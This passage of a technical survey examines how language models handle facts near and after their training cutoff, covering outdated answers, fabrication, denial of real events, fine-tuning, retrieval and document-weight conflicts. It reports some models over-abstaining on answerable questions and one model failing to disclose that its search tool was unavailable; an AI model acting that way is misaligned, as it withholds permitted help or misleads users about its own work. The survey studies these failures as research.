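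Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separate several kinds of wrong answer in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They asked six open models who held positions such as head coach or head of government in a given year, then compared the answers with dated Wikidata records. Llama 2, for which they use a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so that answer was as recent as the training data allowed. But the model also named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left the club before the cutoff. Old copies of pages or thin coverage of recent changes could cause this second kind of error.

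Checking a model's confidence doesn't catch these answers, because the model may have learned the old fact very well. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.49–0.56 at detecting facts that had changed since the cutoff, while a probe trained on the models' internal vectors had 0.80–0.93. If a system could check only 20% of the facts, the probe would find 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a measure of uncertainty about the first token.

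Training data can't include a change that happened after training ended, so the probe must detect something that goes along with change, such as a coach having already stayed unusually long. A baseline that used how quickly such facts change found 49% of the outdated ones, which explains part of the result. Some news from after the assumed cutoff may also have reached the training data. Whatever its source, the signal is a reason for a model to search or add a date to its answer, even when its confidence is high.

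Old benchmarks can score this error incorrectly. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. On those questions, a newer model that gives the current answer is marked wrong, while an older model that gives the outdated answer is marked right.

### Invented details of unknown events

When a question is about an event after the training cutoff, the model has no older answer to repeat, so it must abstain or make something up, as it would for an event that never happened.

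Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, and recorded how often they abstained. Their scores also put limits on the share of wrong answers. If the average score on the scale from 0 to 2 is *s*, then between *s*/2 and *s* of the answers had some correct content. Assuming that abstentions score zero, and writing *a* for the share of abstentions,

**1 − a − s ≤ share of wrong answers ≤ 1 − a − s/2**

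The table applies this to the period after each model's last measured drop.

| Model | Abstained | Average score (0–2) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 0.14 | 73–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 0.19 | 49–58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 0.13 | 41–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 0.05 | 0–2% |

All four models knew very little about these events, yet their rates of fabrication ranged from almost nothing to about three quarters. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference, which strongly supports treating the guess rate separately from knowledge. For three of the models, the period the events come from begins several months before the stated cutoff, so some of the events may appear in their training data. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

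A model that abstains this readily can also decline questions it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, a period about which it had a good deal of information. *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, found that most models declined more often on events from 2023 to 2025, but the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 also declined unusually often on events before its cutoff.

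In a test of fact-checking in Chinese, *CANDY* (2025) found that many models responded to breaking news with invented facts, written in the tone and structure of a news report. On average, they acknowledged their cutoff in fewer than 30% of cases. Only Yi-large did so consistently.

If a prompt forces an answer, inference can make a model look better informed than it is. Li and colleagues asked for companies' quarterly earnings per share and accepted answers within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol got 87% right for results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% for results published after its knowledge boundary. A company's earnings often resemble those of earlier quarters, so many of the later correct answers were probably good estimates. The older Qwen2.5-72B also did about 9 points worse on the later results, which suggests they were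 somewhat harder to estimate.

### Denying that a real event happened

A model can also treat its lack of information as evidence that an event didn't happen. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen," and Perplexity suggested that the user had come across misinformation.

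Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR therefore blames the system that decides when to search, rather than the cutoff. The failure to search explains why the chatbot lacked the information, but not why it denied the event instead of saying it had no record of it.

Models can be wrong about the current date. Gemini 3's pretraining data went up only to 2024. When Andrej Karpathy tested it without an internet connection, it denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It apologised after it gained access to current information.

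Training models to reject false premises may encourage them to deny real events from after their cutoff. One false-premise question in FreshQA is about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, and the correct response is that he wasn't allowed to play. ChatGPT passed 43% of these questions under strict grading, while T5 and PaLM models of any size, which had no chat training, passed at most 2%. PhantomBench similarly rewards a model for rejecting an invented train crash. But to a model with only its weights, a real crash from last week looks much like an invented one. The model can avoid both accepting an invented crash and denying a real one by saying that it has no record of the crash, which could have happened after its cutoff.

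The available measurements of denial are weaker than those of the other two errors. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy in judging claims fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on the most recent ones. The errors include false claims it accepted as well as true claims it rejected, so the drop doesn't measure denial alone.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) paired real news items with negated versions and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly. Llama 3 8B scored 26% on news from before its cutoff and 21% on later news. Random guessing on each version would score 25%, so the results are weak evidence of how the cutoff affects this model. Counting how often models accept, reject or abstain on true reports would measure denial more directly.

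### Training the new facts into the weights

Developers could instead update the weights. Fine-tuning the model on questions and answers about the new facts takes the least compute, but it can damage knowledge already stored in the weights.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on closed-book questions. They tested which questions the model could already answer, then varied the share of training questions it couldn't answer. The model learned new answers more slowly than ones it could already give. As it learned the new answers, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could have answered before. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

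One possible reason is that the new facts overwrite old ones, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with invented people. Another is that the training teaches the model a habit of guessing, because each unknown answer rewards it for stating something its weights don't support. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training didn't do the same damage. That fits the second explanation, but the replacement also removed the new facts that might have overwritten the old ones.

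Continued pretraining is a larger update, in which developers resume next-token training on recent documents. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that it caused the partial drops in their results. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. If continued pretraining on a smaller set of documents produced the middle score, it gave the model substantial but incomplete knowledge of nearly two years of news. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and thinner coverage of recent events could produce a similar pattern.

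A few new documents also give the model too few exposures to each fact, but rewriting them can supply more. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many new texts about the people, places and ideas in a small collection of books and articles, producing several hundred times as much text as the original. After training on the new texts, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered far more closed-book questions about the collection, and its accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Training on the original documents alone did not help. These results fit the storage view, which emphasizes repeated and varied exposure, but the method requires generating and training on a lot of text to add each new fact.

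Knowledge editing methods such as ROME change a single fact directly in a model's weights, without retraining it. They suit a small number of known changes, such as the result of an election. But as Elbadry and colleagues point out, someone must first identify which facts are out of date. An edit may also leave related facts unchanged, so a model could name the new prime minister and still describe the old one's cabinet as current. Benz and colleagues found that some single edits badly damage the whole model.

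Retrieval has done better than fine-tuning in direct comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested models with 7 billion parameters on events after their training cutoffs. Fine-tuning on several paraphrases of each text worked better than using the text once, but retrieval beat both by a wide margin. In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) compared the two methods on questions about subjects of varying popularity. Fine-tuning helped at all levels of popularity, but retrieval did much better on the least popular subjects.

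Even a fully retrained model has a gap between its training cutoff and its release. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, four months after its stated cutoff, and Claude Haiku 5.5 came out that October with a June cutoff. On the day of its release, each model needed a document or a search to reliably answer questions about the previous few months.

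## How far a supplied document reduces fabrication

A supplied document can lower the miss rate even for facts that aren't in the weights, but the guess rate still matters when the document lacks the answer. One can supply the text either by loading a known document whole or by having software search a collection for relevant passages.

### Loading a known document

A user loads a document by pasting or uploading the complete text, then asks about it. This suits a contract, report or set of meeting notes that fits in the context window. The model receives the whole text, so no search step can leave out a relevant paragraph. The model can also combine distant parts of the text, such as a definition on page 2 and an exception on page 40.

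Loading a whole document has two drawbacks. The model has to process every page, even if one sentence holds the answer, and someone has to know which document to load. Kandpal and colleagues avoided the second problem by using oracle documents, which were already known to contain the answer, so their results show roughly the most that a supplied passage could do for the models they tested.

### Retrieval step by step

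RAG suits collections that are too large to load and questions whose source nobody knows in advance. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system worked in six steps:

1. Splitting: they cut every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, which gave 21 million passages.
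2. Indexing: a neural network converted each passage into a vector, and an index stored the vectors for fast searching.
3. Searching: a second network converted the question into a vector, and the system looked for passages whose vectors had the largest product with it. This is called dense retrieval, whereas BM25 compares words.
4. Ranking: the products determined the order of the passages and a probability for each. The system kept the top few, usually five or ten. Some systems add another model that rereads the candidates and reorders them.
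5. Inserting: the system joined each passage to the question.
6. Answering: a language model with 400 million parameters read each combination, and the system weighted the resulting answers by the probabilities of their passages.

In one version, the last step computes

**P(answer) ≈ sum over the retrieved passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)**

Current assistants usually put several passages in one prompt and generate a single answer. Developers also vary how they split and retrieve text. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists systems that split text into sentences or with a sliding window, and others that query a web search engine or a graph database. A split in the wrong place can separate a person's name from the sentence that gives their birthplace.

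On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 44.5% of questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, presumably from its weights.

They then tested whether a new index could update the system's knowledge. For 82 offices whose holders changed between 2016 and 2018, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders with a 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 4–12%. Replacing the index therefore changed most of the answers without retraining.

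### Retrieval and popularity

*When Not to Trust Language Models* compared recall and retrieval for subjects of varying popularity. The researchers built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, by drawing 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata, such as birthplaces and film directors, and turning each fact into a question with a fixed template. They used each subject's page views to measure its popularity and tested ten models.

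Without documents, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%, and a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. Accuracy on questions about directors rose steadily with page views, but accuracy on questions about countries hardly changed, probably because models can often guess a country from a name.

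The researchers then placed a single Wikipedia paragraph above each question, retrieved by either BM25 or a dense retriever called Contriever. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 answering without documents, both overall and on the 4,000 least popular questions. Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points. The gains came from questions about less popular subjects, while on popular ones retrieval helped little or lowered accuracy.

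To find out why, the researchers checked whether the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. Combining their published percentages gives these approximate results for GPT-3:

| Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Lacks the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |
| All questions | 100% | 34% | 41% |

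A good retrieved paragraph greatly improved GPT-3's accuracy, but a bad one halved it. Retrieval corrected wrong answers to 17% of all questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 10%. A bad paragraph does more harm on questions about popular subjects, because the model can more often answer those correctly without retrieval.

### Errors of searching and errors of reading

These results can be divided into errors that follow a successful search and errors that follow a failed one:

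**fabrication rate = P(found) × error rate when found + P(not found) × error rate when not found**

For GPT-3, the fabrication rate is at most about 59% (0.42 × 0.16 + 0.58 × 0.90). Failed searches account for 52 of those 59 percentage points. The figure is an upper limit because PopQA doesn't count abstentions separately, so the calculation treats every miss as a fabrication.

Suppose the same system finds the right paragraph for 95% of questions about common facts and 60% of questions about rare ones. These two percentages are hypothetical, but the error rates are GPT-3's.

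| Fact | Errors after a successful search | Errors after a failed search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.95 × 0.16 = 15.2% | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 19.7% |
| Rare | 0.60 × 0.16 = 9.6% | 0.40 × 0.90 = 36.0% | 45.6% |

Most errors on the common fact are reading errors, while most errors on the rare fact come from failed searches. At these error rates, the two sources contribute equally when the search succeeds about 85% of the time. The real difference between the common and rare facts is probably larger, because a model can often answer a common fact from its weights when the search fails.

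Even with retrieval, a lower guess rate is especially valuable for rare facts. In this calculation, halving the reading errors for the rare fact would lower the total by only 4.8 points, while raising the success rate of the search from 60% to 80% would lower it by 14.8. If the model instead abstained on four fifths of the questions it now gets wrong after a failed search, the total would fall by 28.8 points, to 16.8%.

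Rare facts are harder for a retriever to find as well as harder for a model to recall. *RPDR* (2026) reports that dense retrievers represent rare names poorly, so BM25, which matches the words themselves, does better on the rarest subjects in PopQA. Training a dense retriever on additional examples reversed this result, and the better retrieval led to more accurate answers. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) similarly concludes that retrieval can't close the gap between common and rare facts until developers fix this weakness in the retriever.

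Shared names also make it harder to find the right document. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, so a search for one can return an accurate page about another. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* that less popular subjects share their names more often.

### Current models with and without search

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; experiments updated August 2026) compared four commercial models with and without their built-in web search. Kale used 783 questions about facts from before the models' training cutoffs and 288 questions whose answers had changed since then, such as who currently holds an office. For the second set, Kale also tested a simple external system that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

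| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, Google system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |

On the older facts, search helped the smaller models most and brought them close to the larger ones. The detailed counts fully match these accuracies only for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the other figures are less certain. Haiku searched on 681 of the older questions, which corrected 295 wrong answers, made 33 correct answers wrong and left 143 answers wrong. That is about nine corrections for each new error, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3 on PopQA, although the questions and search systems differ.

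The Google system did much better on changed facts, partly because it always searched. The models with built-in search didn't search for 6–12% of these questions, and they got all of those wrong. The comparison also favours the Google system because Kale chose questions that the top one or two results of an ordinary web search could answer.

Most of the remaining errors came from searching rather than reading. Kale had two annotators examine samples of wrong answers that followed a search. The model had found a good source but failed to use it correctly in no more than 17% of them. The others came from badly worded searches or from outdated or inadequate sources.

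Search can raise or lower the same model's accuracy, depending on the search tool. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search. With Tavily and DDG, it scored 41.0% and 36.1%, both lower than without search. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved with all three tools, probably because it had less parametric knowledge for the search results to override.

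Specialist subjects show a similar difference between models. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which produces fusion by compressing fuel. Retrieval raised Gemma 4's average score from 34.7 to about 49, largely by reducing serious errors. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without retrieval and at most 64.5 with it. Its weights may already have held most of what the retrieved text could provide, or its remaining errors may have had other causes.

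A supplied document doesn't always help a weak model, however. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on seven sets of biomedical questions. The largest average gain for any model was 1.2 points, and retrieval often made the smaller models less accurate. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice of retriever. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may use the same passages better.

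### Long answers and the guess rate

Results for short questions may not carry over to long answers, where the question does not specify which facts to include. OpenAI measured the share of false claims in long answers with web browsing switched off and again with it switched on. The table gives the results for FActScore, in which models write biographies of people whose popularity varies widely.

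| Model | False claims, browsing off | False claims, browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the false claims for the first three models and even more for o4-mini. On long answers about general concepts, it lowered gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims only from 1.1% to 0.7%. This fits the expectation that search helps most with obscure subjects, but the evidence is indirect because OpenAI didn't divide the biographies by popularity.

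Comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking shows how much the guess rate can matter. Their closed-book knowledge of short facts was nearly the same. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a table of benchmark results, gives 54% correct and 46% wrong for o3, and 55% correct and 40% wrong for gpt-5-thinking. Yet the rate of false claims in o3's biographies was over six times as high. Most of that difference probably came from which details each model stated and which it left out. Even with browsing, o3 made more false claims than gpt-5-thinking did without it.

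Accuracy scores can't separate these effects. In Kale's test, search cut GPT-5-mini's miss rate on older facts from 48% to 15%. If its guess rate stayed the same, fabrication would fall by about two thirds, but a rise in the guess rate with search would reduce that benefit. Kalai and colleagues measured a guess rate of 25% for this model on SimpleQA. Starting from that figure, the rate would have to rise to about 77% to cancel the benefit.

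Kale doesn't report abstentions, but we have some reason to expect the guess rate to rise with search. The average gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.08–0.14 without search to 0.17–0.27 with it. Kale found that the models had become overconfident, so a wrong answer after a search may be more convincing than one given from the weights alone.

Developers can also train models to report a failed search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving models tasks that normally require search while their search tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Neither model could search, so the difference was in what they disclosed rather than what they could find.

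### How much to rely on sources

One position is that models should take facts from sources whenever possible, since sources are easier to update and check. Relying on what a model learned in training is particularly unreliable for rare subjects. Braslavski and colleagues asked models for long descriptions of rivers, natural disasters and car models without supplying documents, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74–88% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular subjects and 50–63% of its claims about the least popular. Some unsupported claims may be true, since articles on obscure subjects are often short, but an error rate close to the unsupported share would be too high for a reference work.

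Cost is a weak objection to using search for short questions. Kale calculated that built-in search added about one cent per question and two to three cents per corrected answer on older facts, excluding the cost of processing the extra text.

The opposing view is that searching for every statement is impractical and that a model still needs a lot of knowledge to write well. Braslavski and colleagues extracted 25–30 facts from each long answer. At a cent per search, checking them all would cost 25–30 cents per answer and add many delays. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which sets harder research tasks, models already averaged between 9 and 22 searches per task. More searching did not guarantee a better result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 22 searches and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 14, but their scores were almost the same.

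A model also needs knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question in which "MCP" clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. More searching wouldn't fix this, because the model misread the abbreviation before it searched.

A language model can begin an answer from a document and complete it from knowledge in its weights. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote about Hemingway, it relied on one retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, it no longer depended on a particular passage. The language model without retrieval could finish both titles from the same beginnings, so the passages mainly prompted the system to produce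 titles already stored in its weights.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared training small models on rare PopQA facts with supplying those facts through retrieval. From the weights alone, the models answered 82% of the questions at 1.7 billion parameters and 90% at 4 billion, with prompts of 75 tokens. Retrieval needed 90 to 827 tokens. It did better than the weights when each indexed passage was a single sentence, but worse when the index held larger chunks, as it does in most practical systems. With both methods, the models answered 98–99%. The comparison favours the weights, because someone had already chosen the facts and written training sentences for them.

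Both positions allow a model to use supplied sources for some questions and its own knowledge for others. The evidence for supplying sources is strongest for rare and changing facts, while the cost argument mostly concerns common background facts that strong models seldom get wrong. In practice, it is difficult to tell these two kinds of fact apart before answering. Yona and colleagues call this a control problem, distinct from the storage problem that search solves.

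### Deciding when to search

The simplest rule for deciding when to search is based on the subject's popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the system searched only if the subject's page views fell below a threshold. For each kind of fact, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of development questions. The best version had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph for popular subjects and used Contriever to retrieve text for the rest. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that used the same approach for every question.

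The rule could also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half, since GPT-3 with BM25 needed to search on only 40% of the questions. It saved little with small models, which had to search almost every time. The rule would skip a search even for an obscure detail about a celebrity, and its thresholds need updating for each model.

A more general rule compares the expected benefit of a search with its cost. Let *q* be the probability that the model's own answer is correct, *r* the probability that its answer would be correct after a search, *V* the value of a correct answer and *c* the cost of searching. Searching is worthwhile if

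**(r − q) × V > c**

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *q* from memory and *r* after a search. A correct answer is worth ten cents and a search costs one cent. If *r* is 0.9, the model should search whenever *q* is below 0.8. If the search engine is poor and *r* is only 0.5, the model should search only when *q* is below 0.4. A rare name can lower both probabilities, so rarity alone doesn't determine whether the model should search.

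Searching only when it helps can improve answers more than searching every time. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compared never searching, always searching and an ideal selector that picks the better option for each question. With a Llama model, BM25 and Natural Questions, one measure of answer quality was 0.306 without searching, 0.345 with searching every time and 0.448 with ideal selection. On another measure, searching every time lowered quality from 0.439 to 0.329, while ideal selection raised it to 0.538. A real selector has to choose without both answers' scores, so it will achieve only part of this gain.

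Many assistants let the model decide whether to search, and it tends to search too often on familiar questions and too rarely on urgent ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 87% of Kale's older questions, although it had already answered over a third of those correctly without search. Yet it failed to search on 9% of the questions about changed facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that such decisions are hard to test because models have different training data, so one model may need to search for an answer that another already knows. Its search test therefore uses obscure subjects and questions that combine several facts, which most models are unlikely to answer from their weights.

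The model's confidence can serve as an estimate of *q*. Kale found that searching only when confidence was low balanced accuracy and cost well. The system should measure confidence before it offers the search tool, because the models' estimates were much better calibrated when the tool was absent. For long answers, some systems described in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* check for missing information as the model writes and search only when they detect it, instead of searching separately for every claim.

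Kale also grouped accuracy by the number of searches. On older facts, GPT-5 scored 92% when it didn't search, 85% after one search and 71% after two. The model probably searched more on harder questions, so these figures don't show that searching harmed the answers. A fair test would compare accuracy on the same questions with different search limits.

Since confidence does little to reveal outdated answers, a system can simply always search for current office-holders, prices and records.

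## What still goes wrong when a document is supplied

A system that always searches will give the model some text, but the text may not answer the question. Even when it does, the model may answer from its weights instead, or cite the text for a claim it doesn't support. Some of these errors are more likely and harder to notice when the fact is rare.

### Wrong pages and namesakes

A retriever returns its highest-ranked passages even when none of them is useful. On PopQA, GPT-3 was less accurate with such passages than with no text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) scores the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model using F1, a measure of answer quality that here runs from 0 to 100. The model scored 86.1 when the right passage was among those retrieved and 54.3 when it was missing.

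A page about a namesake can do more harm than an unrelated page. Suppose a user asks where a notary called John Baker was born, and the search returns the biography of a surgeon called John Baker. The model can copy the surgeon's birthplace exactly from the page. The answer is false, but a user who follows the citation will find that birthplace on a real page. The model probably has no stored birthplace for an obscure notary, whereas for a famous one it might have a birthplace that conflicted with the page.

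Better retrievers miss fewer pages, but none can reliably separate two people with the same name unless the question includes another detail, such as an occupation or a date.

### Passages that lack the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still leave out the fact in question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases from reading errors. It calls a context sufficient if the context contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated page can count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels about 93% of the time.

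The strongest models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models made errors or abstained even with sufficient context. Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. A passage can't remove that much knowledge from a model, so most of the increase must come from guessing, apparently because the passage made Gemma treat the question as answerable.

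Insufficient passages sometimes help, so a system can't simply discard them. A passage might name the film a question is about, and the model might then recall the director from its weights. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered by 2–10%. Recall from the weights helps least with rare facts, which the weights are less likely to contain.

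Newer models still differ in how they handle missing information. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* used 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a metric that a long document doesn't contain. In August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The best models rarely invent evidence on this test, but high overall capability doesn't guarantee a good score.

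### When the document and the weights disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. A passage might now give Pisa as Dante's birthplace. If the model answers "Pisa", it has followed the passage, and if it answers "Florence", it has followed its weights. They measured the balance with

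**memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)**

Models often gave the answer they had learned in training even when the passage contradicted it, and larger models did so more often. Models whose retriever had supplied unreliable passages during training also relied more on their weights. Adding altered passages to the training data taught models to follow the text and improved their results on unfamiliar data by 4–7%.

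That remedy works only if the passage is right. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what happens when it is wrong, using over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. The researchers changed the answers in the supplied text, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. Six leading models, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with the false one over 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the false answer was far from the truth, and more likely when they had little confidence in their own answer.

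A simplified calculation shows why confidence matters. Suppose only two answers are in play, and the model turns their scores into probabilities in the usual way. If the weights give the stored answer a score of *s* and the page gives its answer a score of *c*, then

**P(answer from the page) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eˢ)**

If *c* is 4, the model follows the page 95% of the time for a rare fact with a stored score of 1, but only 12% of the time for a famous fact with a stored score of 6.

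It makes sense for a model to follow a supplied page when the page is more likely to be right than the model's own answer. Suppose pages about an obscure poet are right 60% of the time, and the model alone would be right 20% of the time. Following the page triples the model's accuracy, but 40% of its answers are still wrong. Correct pages help so much because the model has only a weak memory of the poet, and for the same reason it has little to check a false page against.

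*ClashEval* improved accuracy by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, then choosing the more confident answer. This helps when the model has stored the fact well. It can do little when the model barely knows the fact, because the model will nearly always be more confident in the answer it gives with the document.

### How training data sets the balance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people to find where this behaviour comes from (*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*). They tested whether the models could recall details about these people and whether they could read details about new people from the prompt. They also gave the models prompts that contradicted the training data to see which source the models followed.

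When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts from its parameters but not to use facts given in its context. Adding a reworded description of the same person to the document taught it to do both, since it could predict the repeated details from the earlier description. It learned to use the context before it learned to recall. But relying on earlier text had never led to a wrong prediction during training. When the context contradicted a fact this model had learned, it consistently followed the context, even if it had learned the original fact with high confidence.

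The researchers then altered 1% of the details in the first description and left the later one unchanged. Once the model had learned the facts well, it began to favor what was stored in its weights over the supplied text, but it also became much worse at using text about new people. Everyone in the training data appeared equally often, so the model eventually learned the facts about all of them, and training then gave it little pressure to keep using the supplied text.

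A skewed distribution largely prevented this decline. In the third column below, how often each person appears follows Zipf's law. The figures are from the end of training and are for reading about people new to the model.

| Details altered | Accuracy, equal frequency | Accuracy, skewed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to people who appear rarely in the training data. The model never learned about them well enough to answer without the document, so training kept rewarding it for reading the document.

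With a skewed distribution and 1% of details altered, the model came to rely on its weights for the most frequent 5% of people, but it kept following the document for the rarest 5% throughout training. It sometimes did this even when it could recall the right detail without the document, so a false document can override a rare fact the model has learned. With the skew but no altered details, the model favoured the document at every level of confidence.

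The heavy-tailed distribution that leaves many facts poorly stored may therefore also preserve a model's ability to read about them. If so, developers could damage this ability by removing too much repetition from their training data or balancing the data too evenly. The experiments used eight-layer models and only four details per person, but the researchers report the same training dynamics in real language models.

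### Longer texts and the pull of the weights

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing the Unseen* that parametric knowledge increasingly influences what models write as the context gets longer.

One possible reason is that attention has more text to cover. Suppose an attention head gives the relevant token a score of 10 and each of *n* irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The relevant token then receives

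**share of attention = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)**

If a relevant token's attention score is 10 points higher than that of each irrelevant token, it receives about 96% of the attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 18% when there are 100,000. Trained models can learn larger score gaps for long texts, so the actual drop is probably much smaller. But when a model does draw less on the document, it can still write a fluent answer from its weights, as happened when researchers disabled a model's retrieval heads.

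The harm from overlooking a detail in the document depends on what the weights contain. A model that overlooks Dante's birthplace in a 300-page history can still answer "Florence", but if it overlooks the notary's, it may fall back on a town typical for people of that region. Long prompts therefore do the most harm when the fact is rare in the training data, although Fu and colleagues describe the effect of length on parametric knowledge in general, not on rare facts.

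They also found that recall of facts from the weights didn't improve along with retrieval from the text, and that better retrieval could interfere with recall. Their Hybrid Needle-in-a-Haystack test measures both abilities, while the usual hidden-sentence test measures only retrieval. Qwen 2.5 models did much better on the hybrid test than Llama 3.1 models, including the 70-billion-parameter version.

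The test helps a user choose a model but doesn't fix the problem. A user can also shorten the prompt by supplying only the relevant chapter or by using retrieval to select passages, but both bring back the risk of leaving out the answer.

### Legal research tools

Several companies sell legal research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of them on over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

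The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, at 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

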